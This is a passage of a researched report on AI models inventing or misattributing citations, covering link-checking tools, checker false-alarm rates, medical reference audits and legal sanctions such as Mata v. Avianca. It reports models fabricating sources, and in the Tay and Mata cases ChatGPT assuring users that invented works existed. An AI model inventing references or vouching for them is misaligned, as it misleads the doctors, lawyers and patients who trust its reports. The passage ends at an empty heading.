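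Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program called urlhealth so they could repair bad links. The program requests each address and checks the archive if the server replies that the page doesn't exist. It then labels the link live, dead, likely invented or unknown. The model can replace bad links and run the check again. On 435 questions, the share of bad links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

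The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. A more detailed breakdown labels 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely invented, possibly because it includes links that the model later replaced. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites blocked it. The repair also depends on the model acting on the warnings, and in an early trial the smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, in some cases through 14 rounds.

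### Does the page support the claim?

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four search-based chatbots: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the chatbots' sentences, although the answers scored an average of 4.5 out of 5 for perceived usefulness.

Newer studies measure different things, so no single figure replaces this one. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of these models' claims, with GPT-5 Mini lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest.

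Under the strict scoring, a citation at the end of a passage counted as covering every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may be sentences the citation wasn't meant to support. A language model judged the claims after the researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments.

More searching reduced the share of claims that the cited pages supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92% of the time. The researchers think that models confuse facts from different pages as the material grows.

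Amani and colleagues split answers into individual claims and found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Some of the other claims matched a page cited elsewhere in the answer, or one the model found but didn't cite. At least 15% to 20% matched nothing the search had returned. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

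*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, reports a much better result from a separate study, in which Xu and others judged only about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. Estimates of unsupported claims therefore range from about 11% to 61%, even without counting the runs with very long searches. None is directly comparable with the 2023 audit, but together they give readers little reason to trust a citation without opening it.

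### When search finds a work that doesn't exist

Search can also return works that don't exist. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a bibliography and can't match it to any document, it sometimes creates an entry from the reference alone. The entry is labeled "CITATION" and has no abstract, but it collects citations like any other. This is useful for real works that Google Scholar can't reach, such as books that exist only in print, but it also makes invented references look real.

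The article wrongly attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations in an entry of this kind. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find it, ChatGPT replied that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the article as fake because it found a post by the supposed authors, but its answer varied with the prompt.

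Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so models usually can't read these entries directly. But library search systems and reference managers can spread their details to pages that models do read. Tay also found papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that cited the article. A human error may therefore have started the chain, though the papers were so poor that their dates may be wrong.

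OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large index of research papers, don't appear to create entries from references alone. Tools that search them are therefore safer, but loose matching can still link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and the invented reference appears to have a source.

### How an automatic checker works

CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues built for GhostCite, checks a reference in four steps:

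1. Parse: software splits the reference into authors, title, year and venue.
2. Search: the program looks for the title among its earlier results, then in scholarly indexes and on the open web. Other checkers query OpenAlex or Crossref, where publishers register DOIs.
3. Compare: the program measures how similar the title is to the closest match.
4. Decide: it accepts the reference if the similarity is above 0.9. If not, a language model parses the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled it, and the search runs once more before the program rejects it.

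Suppose a paper cites "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Turning one into the other takes about 33 single-character changes, and the longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is roughly 1 − 33/78 = 0.58 and the checker rejects the reference. But the reference is corrupted rather than fabricated, because the paper exists. Xu and colleagues found the wrong title in 16 papers and traced it to a likely source, the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

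Comparing authors as well as titles helps detect false references. Romero and Choudhary (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, found that the most common sign of a false reference was an author list that matched no real publication, even when the title looked credible. But models also often get the co-authors of real papers wrong, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the work was invented.

Asking a language model to check references entirely on its own works badly. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, with search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. As in the main GhostCite experiment, the search settings may not have worked properly.

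### Why most warnings can be wrong

*CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses a language model to compare references with web pages and scholarly records. The model can allow for harmless differences such as abbreviated names. When the researchers replaced the model with exact text matching, only 22.5% of the references flagged as false were actually false.

Rao and colleagues describe CiteAudit's accuracy as 97% on generated cases and 90% on real ones. These figures are actually F1 scores, which combine the share of false references caught with the share of warnings that are right. Plain accuracy was 97% on both sets. The counts show why the F1 score fell:

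| | Generated cases | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| False references caught | 2,500 of 2,500 | 467 of 467 |
| True references flagged | 167 of 3,586 (4.7%) | 100 of 2,889 (3.5%) |
| Warnings that were right | 94% | 82% |
| F1 score | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The checker wrongly flagged a smaller share of true references in the real cases than in the generated set. Its F1 score was lower in the real cases only because 14% of their references were false, compared with 41% in the generated set, so there were more true references to flag wrongly for every false one.

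In most reference lists, false references are much rarer than 14%. If p is the share of references that are false, r the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of true references that it flags, then

share of warnings that are right = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If 1 reference in 100 is false, a set of 10,000 contains 100 false references. CiteAudit would flag all 100, but it would also flag about 343 of the 9,900 true ones (3.5%), so only 23% of its warnings would be right.

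Other checkers would do far worse. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on three documents with 71 sound references and 33 false or faulty ones. The last two columns of the table apply their results to the same 10,000 references.

| Checker | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 | True references flagged, of 9,900 | Warnings that would be right |
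|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | about 2,800 | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | about 3,900 | 2.2% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | about 4,700 | 1.9% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | about 7,400 | 1.0% |

HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the faulty ones, so its warnings were no better than chance on this test. It is designed for papers in one conference format, which may not have suited these documents. Badalova and Mayr also found that the checkers often misread references in PDF files and that their databases lack some real works. The test covered only three documents, so the rates are rough, but the rate of false warnings would have to be many times lower for most warnings to be right.

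An automatic checker can wrongly flag very few references and still produce mostly false alarms. The program CiteVerifier checked about 2.2 million references from conference papers and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing the flagged references and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. The first two groups were false alarms, and they made up 71% of the flagged references but less than 0.1% of all the references checked.

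Researchers can estimate how many references in a collection are invented without judging each one. The software used in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) at first failed to find 4.9% of references. Excluding non-academic sources reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. The share of unmatched references had been fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated that earlier level as the software's own error and counted only the later increase as invented references. An editor can't use this method to decide which references to remove.

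### What existence checks cannot catch

A checker that compares only titles, such as CiteVerifier, accepts a real title with invented authors. One that searches Google Scholar may accept an invented work that has an entry there. Checking bibliographic details also can't show whether a source supports the claim it's cited for. Yuan and colleagues present CiteAudit as a way to assess support, but the pipeline they tested compares only the title, authors, web address and venue.

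An existing page may also be a poor source. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), researchers put 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reports that a detector labelled as AI-generated about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages it could classify. Such detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. If a page contains an invented reference, a model that searches can repeat it, even if the model never invents one itself.

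## What harm can invented sources do in medicine?

An invented source can make it look as though researchers have tested a dose, diagnosis or treatment when they haven't. Such references have appeared in thousands of medical papers and a United States government report on children's health. The people who found them warn of danger to patients, but don't report tracing any patient's injury to a false reference.

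### Why readers trust a reference

Few doctors or patients have time to review the research behind a recommendation, so they take references as a sign that somebody else has. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors reported that checking a chatbot's references gave them a sense of security. The check works if they open each source, but at a glance, a list of real journals and familiar names is just as reassuring when the articles don't exist. Patients are less able to check, since many lack the time, database access or specialist knowledge, as *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out.

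In *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, Moskatel and Zhang (2023) asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether each of 47 drugs prevents migraine, and requested three citations for each drug "if they exist". They compared the answers with American drug approvals and an American Academy of Neurology guideline. Five of the drugs were controls with no role in preventing migraine, including the antibiotic ceftriaxone and the heartburn drug famotidine.

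ChatGPT's output reported some evidence for clomipramine, an antidepressant that the guideline recommends against for migraine. It cited an invented trial in which the drug reduced the frequency and intensity of attacks in 39 patients over 16 weeks. It also described the evidence for famotidine as limited, but cited an invented study in which famotidine and a painkiller together worked.

Adding up Moskatel and Zhang's results by type of drug shows where the real papers were:

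| Drugs | Papers cited | Existed | Existed and were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 approved or well supported | 42 | 26 | 22 |
| 7 the guideline recommends against | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 with no role in migraine | 12 | 0 | 0 |

ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, invented the largest share of references for the drugs with the least evidence, presumably because it had no real studies to recall. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but any model that names a source when it should decline to could follow the same pattern. People who ask about a doubtful treatment would then be the most likely to get false evidence for it.

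A language model can also give wrong references for its diagnoses. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* reports that GPT-4 gave 201 references to justify its diagnoses. Of these, 70 were correct, 91 contained errors, and 40 did not exist.

### Medical tests since 2023

ChatGPT often invented medical references in early tests. When Jocelyn Gravel and colleagues asked it 20 medical questions, it invented 41 of the 59 references it gave. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers for *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*. Of the 115 references in those papers, 54 did not exist, 53 cited real works with wrong details, and 8 were correct.

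In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (2024), Chelli, Descamps and colleagues gave language models the criteria that 11 published systematic reviews had used to search for all the relevant studies of treatments for shoulder tendon problems. The hallucination rate was 28.6% for GPT-4, 39.6% for GPT-3.5 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong, so some may be corrupted references to real papers.

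Only 42 of GPT-4's other 85 references were randomised trials, although the prompt asked only for such trials. They assign patients to treatments by chance and so give the best evidence of whether a treatment works.

Some newer models still invent many medical references when they can't search. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models in March 2026 for recent papers on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injury and stroke. They switched search off and told the models not to fabricate anything. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its 100 references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

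The rates varied greatly by topic. GPT-5.3 invented seven of its ten references on dangerously high pressure inside the skull but none on cooling patients to protect the brain. Ten references per topic are too few to rank the topics, but a doctor who got good references on one question couldn't assume the next set would be as good.

Even when a model invents few references, most of its answers can contain a citation error. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, ChatGPT-5 invented about 7% of its references, but all the references were fully correct in only 28 of its 350 answers.

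### Well-known and little-known disorders

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that GPT-4o invented far fewer references for depression than for two less familiar mental disorders. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked it for two reviews each of major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. One review of each disorder was a general overview, and the other covered treatments delivered through apps or websites.

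Each prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 academic references, preferably from the last ten years. The researchers used plain prompts, without retrieval, to imitate how a typical researcher would ask. They checked each reference much as Walters and Wilder had. The table shows how many references GPT-4o invented.

| Disorder | General review | Review of digital treatments | Both reviews |
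|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The difference between depression and each of the other disorders was statistically significant. The specialised reviews had a higher rate overall (24% compared with 17%), but that difference could be due to chance, and for body dysmorphic disorder the specialised reviews had a lower rate.

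Linardon and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned less about the less familiar disorders because fewer texts discuss them. They report that researchers have run over 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. There may have been too few suitable papers for GPT-4o to cite. An invented trial does more damage in a small field because it makes up a larger share of the apparent evidence.

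Of the 141 real references, 77 were fully accurate and 64 had at least one error, most often in the DOI. In the general review of body dysmorphic disorder, only 3 of 21 were fully accurate. The paper's abstract describes "nearly two-thirds" of all the references as fabricated or inaccurate, but the correct share is 99 of 176, or 56%. The abstract's figure is probably too high because the discussion section swaps the 77 and the 64.

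GPT-4o also attached a DOI to 33 of the 35 invented references, and 21 of these DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who checked only whether the links worked would have accepted those 21 references.

The study's main weakness is that GPT-4o wrote each review only once. The statistical tests treat the 176 references as independent, but they come from just six outputs, and one unusually bad review could have produced the 46% figure. The advantage for depression is more believable because it appears in both kinds of review and fits the evidence that models recall well-known works best.

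### Working links and supported claims

SourceCheckup, a program by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou, measures separately whether a chatbot's links work and whether the pages support its medical advice. They describe it in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). It works in four steps:

1. The program generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
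2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into separate statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources and decides whether at least one of them supports it.

The program then reports the share of links that open a page, the share of statements that have support, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. Suppose an answer makes five statements and gives two working links that support four of the statements between them. It scores 100% for links and 80% for statements, but it doesn't count as fully supported.

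Doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to test GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

Wu and colleagues tested five models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The four models without search produced many links that didn't work. GPT-4 with web search largely avoided this problem, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Only about 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro, which had no search, were fully supported.

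The unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. If 70% of statements have support and the failures are independent, an answer with just three statements would be fully supported only 34% of the time (0.7³). GPT-4 with search fully supported slightly over half of its answers. The kind of question probably explains some of the clustering, since only 30% of this model's answers were fully supported on the Reddit questions, which are the closest to what patients ask in their own words.

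In one answer, GPT-4 with search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and need less energy. SourceCheckup checks only whether a source supports a statement, so the dose may still have been right. But a doctor who opened the link to confirm it would have found figures for a different type of machine.

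Wu and colleagues reported these results in February 2024, and newer models may do better. The choice of search tool can also matter more than the choice of model. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) describe tests that librarians ran in August and September 2024. ChatGPT invented 70% of its references and the search engine Perplexity invented 3%, while OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, invented none. The librarians checked whether the articles existed and were on the right topic, but not whether they supported particular claims.

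### Invented references in medical journals

Maxim Topaz, who led the biomedical test of 26 models, also led an audit of published papers that appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The audit covered PubMed Central's open-access collection, a free archive of medical and biological research. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that it included about 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026.

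The audit checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number. Software looked up the paper with each number and compared its details with those in the reference, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Further filters removed false alarms, such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had the work, and otherwise recorded a wrong identifier.

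The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to 1 in 458 for papers from 2025, and by early 2026 (the data cover seven weeks of that year) it had reached 1 in 277, roughly ten times the 2023 level. Many news reports give a twelvefold increase, which is the rise in the rate of fabricated references, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

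About 91% of the references that the software labelled as fabricated were fabricated, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 may be mistakes. The audit probably missed many more fabricated references than that, but Topaz and his co-authors did not estimate how many. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so the software could catch an invented reference only if it carried another work's number. The software did not check the 28.5 million references without a PubMed number. It would also have passed some works that don't exist because Google Scholar has entries for them.

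Most affected papers contained only one or two fabricated references, but 246 had at least three. The worst example that CIDRAP describes is a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were false. The false references closely matched the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

References like these look very much like a language model made them up, but the audit could not show who or what wrote them. The evidence for blaming language models is mainly timing. The rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. Topaz and his co-authors reason that language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication.

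That delay explains only part of the gap. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so papers written with it could have appeared by mid-2023, a year before the increase began. Researchers may have been slow to adopt it or to finish the papers they wrote with it.

The letter lists other possible causes, including changes in which journals the archive covers and more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. One pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. But paper mills can use language models too, so evidence of a paper mill doesn't rule out a model as the source of the references.

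If all the older causes had stayed at their 2023 level, they would account for only about 4 of the 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. Language models are the most likely explanation for most of the rest. Proving it would take evidence from the authors, such as drafts or chat records.

### From journal articles to guidelines

Guidelines tell doctors which treatments to use, and the committees that write them rely heavily on reviews. In the *Lancet* audit, 16.7 of every 10,000 review articles included a false citation, compared with 10.6 of every 10,000 other papers. Reviews usually cite more works, which creates more chances to include a false one, so the difference doesn't show that people who write reviews are more careless.

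A false reference can easily get into a general overview of a subject as background. It should be harder for one to get into a systematic review that combines the results of trials, because somebody has to obtain the report of each trial and copy out its data.

In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), Topaz says that some of the false citations already appear in "systematic reviews that inform clinical care". Topaz doesn't say there how many do, or name a guideline that relied on one. The article also reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when the audit took place, which is a reason to expect the problem to last.

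Fraudulent papers that do exist have already spread further. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* identified 17 systematic reviews that each cited paper-mill articles at least three times. A US federal rule from January 2023 cited one of these reviews when it added uterine cancers to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. This shows how a bad source can get from a journal to a government decision through a review, though it doesn't show that the rule was wrong or depended on the fraudulent articles.

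### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on the causes of chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not appear to exist (*The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*).

One missing study, on anxiety in adolescents, listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Keyes told NOTUS that she had worked on the subject but had not written that paper, and the journal issue cited in the report did not contain it. The report cited two other missing studies to support a claim that drug advertising had led to more prescriptions of antidepressants and ADHD drugs for children.

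A fourth source was cited for a claim that doctors overprescribe medicine in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. Its supposed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, denied writing it. Farber had done similar research, but it used data from 2011 to 2015 on one public insurance programme in Texas. He thought the report's conclusion would be an overgeneralisation even if it had cited that research correctly.

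The report also misused real sources, errors that a check for nonexistent works would have missed. It cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs, but the review had compared antidepressants only with each other and with placebos. It also cited a study of college students as evidence about screens and children's sleep.

The health department called the problems "minor citation and formatting errors" and removed the seven references. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the new version cited other sources for the same findings and reworded the findings in some places. Looking for sources after reaching a conclusion is less reliable than starting from the evidence, because the search favours sources that agree with the conclusion.

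Experts told Tuquero that nonexistent titles and misdescribed papers are hallmarks of AI-generated text. The errors therefore likely came from a language model, but they don't prove it, because people invented and garbled references before chatbots existed.

The administration planned to use the report to develop policy recommendations later in 2025 and had asked Congress for $500 million for Kennedy's programme, according to NPR's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). Neither NPR nor NOTUS identifies a policy or a child's treatment that depended on one of the seven missing studies.

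### Risk and documented harm

Researchers have documented false references in chatbot answers, journals and a government report, but they describe injury to patients as a possibility. Seifi and Seyfi warn that false citations "may create downstream patient-safety risk" if doctors accept them without checking. Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, warns in a University of Eastern Finland statement about the audit that errors could reach patient care if false references enter the evidence base. Moskatel and Zhang suggest that invented articles might lead patients to ask for useless migraine drugs, but their study involved no patients.

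Medical advice can be right even when the references given for it are invented. ChatGPT was right about all 14 of the established migraine drugs, although 16 of the 42 papers it cited for them did not exist. A patient who took one of those drugs on its advice would still have received a suitable treatment.

An investigator tracing an injury to a false reference would have to show that a doctor or patient relied on it, that they would otherwise have chosen differently, and that the choice caused the injury. Medical records usually list the drug and dose but not the article the doctor relied on, so such a case could easily go unnoticed.

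## What harm have invented sources done in law?

Invented sources in court filings have wasted the time and money of courts and opposing parties, delayed a settlement and led judges to throw out arguments. At least one trial judge has relied on decisions that didn't exist. Worldwide, more than 2,300 court cases have involved material that AI invented. New cases seem to have become rarer during 2026, but lawyers who use AI also attribute false quotations and rulings to real decisions, and these errors are harder to notice than invented decisions.

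### Why case citations are easy to imitate

Courts in the United States and England have to follow many earlier decisions, so a lawyer usually supports an argument by citing cases in which a judge accepted it. The case cited as "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" does not exist, but every part of the citation looks right. It follows the fixed form for case citations, giving the two parties, then the volume, series and page of a published collection of decisions, then the court and the year.

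Volumes of court decisions print one after another, so almost any plausible volume and page number will fall within a real decision. The page given for *Varghese* belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*. Quickly checking that the citation leads to a case would therefore not show that *Varghese* was invented.

Models recall cases less accurately than statutes. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every law and precedent that models named in their exam answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were false, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. This fits the Thai test, in which the best models almost never invented a section of a statute.

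### Mata v. Avianca

*Varghese* comes from the best-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

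Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its research service, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it gave general statements but no cases. When he then entered prompts such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it invented cases.

Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, but he hadn't read any of the cases.

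Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find several of them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. On 25 April, LoDuca filed excerpts, six of them from decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One invented decision, *Varghese*, named three real judges, one of whom sat on a different appeals court. It first described a claim over one man's death, then another man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent.

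Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. His first account suggested that he had asked before at least one of the filings and that the answer had misled him. He later told the court that he had asked in May, when he already suspected that the case was false. He had also searched for the full decision and failed to find it.

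The lawyers didn't admit what had happened until 25 May. In June, Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. He fined the two of them and their firm $5,000 jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge to whom they had falsely attributed a decision. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted it in March or April.

### What early models knew about American cases

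Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how well models knew real cases. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions across 14 tasks.

| Difficulty | What the model had to supply |
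|---|---|
| Low | Whether the case exists; which court decided it; its citation; who wrote the opinion |
| Moderate | Whether the court upheld or reversed the decision below; a quotation; a case it cites; the year in which a later decision overruled it |
| High | Whether two cases agree; the facts; how the case reached the court; what happened afterwards; the core legal question; the central holding (the rule the decision established) |

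Dahl and colleagues compared the answers for nine tasks with existing records. They had no such records for the last five, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can also give the same wrong answer twice, so the error rates for these five tasks are minimums.

On the nine tasks with known answers, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 fell between them, in that order. The models did best at confirming that a case existed, partly because they tended to answer yes for any case. They did about as well as guessing when deciding whether two cases agreed. They gave contradictory answers at least 59% of the time when asked about a case's core legal question and 63% when asked about its central holding.

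All four models did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. When the question was which court decided a case, guessing explains some of the gap, since there is one Supreme Court and 94 district courts. But the models also did better on famous Supreme Court cases, and worse on the Court's oldest and newest ones. Models show the same popularity bias with academic papers, and it works against most litigants, who need to know the law of their local court.

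Dahl and colleagues also gave the models two tasks with false premises. They asked about a dissent by a judge who hadn't dissented, and about the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that still stands. The models often supplied an answer. Llama 2 usually rejected the premise, but in many cases by denying that a real case or judge existed. People without legal training are especially likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law, and a model that accepts the idea can supply a false authority for it.

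All four models were also overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for PaLM 2, 10 for GPT-3.5, 19 for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than PaLM 2's or GPT-3.5's did.

These error rates don't measure how many citations in a typical brief would be false, because the researchers chose the cases at random and few lawyers would ever ask about most of them.

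### Newer models and legal research tools

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, came closer to measuring what happens in a brief. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the citation combined the name of one case with the volume and page of another.

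The rate was about 25% for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23% for an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. GPT-3.5 did much better here than in the earlier test, probably because it could choose which cases to cite. It mostly chose landmark decisions, with a median of more than 500 citations.

Even a low error rate can put false citations in many documents. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 case citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate (1 − 0.9877²⁰) and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, so the true shares should be lower. The test doesn't include models released in 2026.

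Lawyers can also use research tools that search a legal database before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested several commercial tools and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that vendors had marketed some of these tools as hallucination-free.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) describes the errors as "incorrect or misgrounded answers", so the count includes real sources that don't support the answer and isn't a rate of invented cases.

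In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania fined a lawyer $4,000 for a motion with eight "fake citations" from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). But the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania describes authorities that didn't support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or didn't contain the quoted words, rather than cases that were invented.

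### What the database of court cases counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps the most widely used list of legal cases involving AI hallucinations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

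Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that a party relied on material that AI invented. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though there are some exceptions. The list covers false quotations and arguments as well as nonexistent cases. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most entries involve people representing themselves.

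The total can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. It also leaves out false citations that no one noticed and those a judge noticed but didn't write about. In June 2026, 1,116 of about 1,600 entries came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). That is partly because American court records are easy to search.

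The trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as more old cases are found. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, the current total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has found more than 200 of them since then. Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the number of affected filings was growing steadily, but their graph shows a running total, which can't fall even if new cases become less frequent.

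### Real cases with false contents

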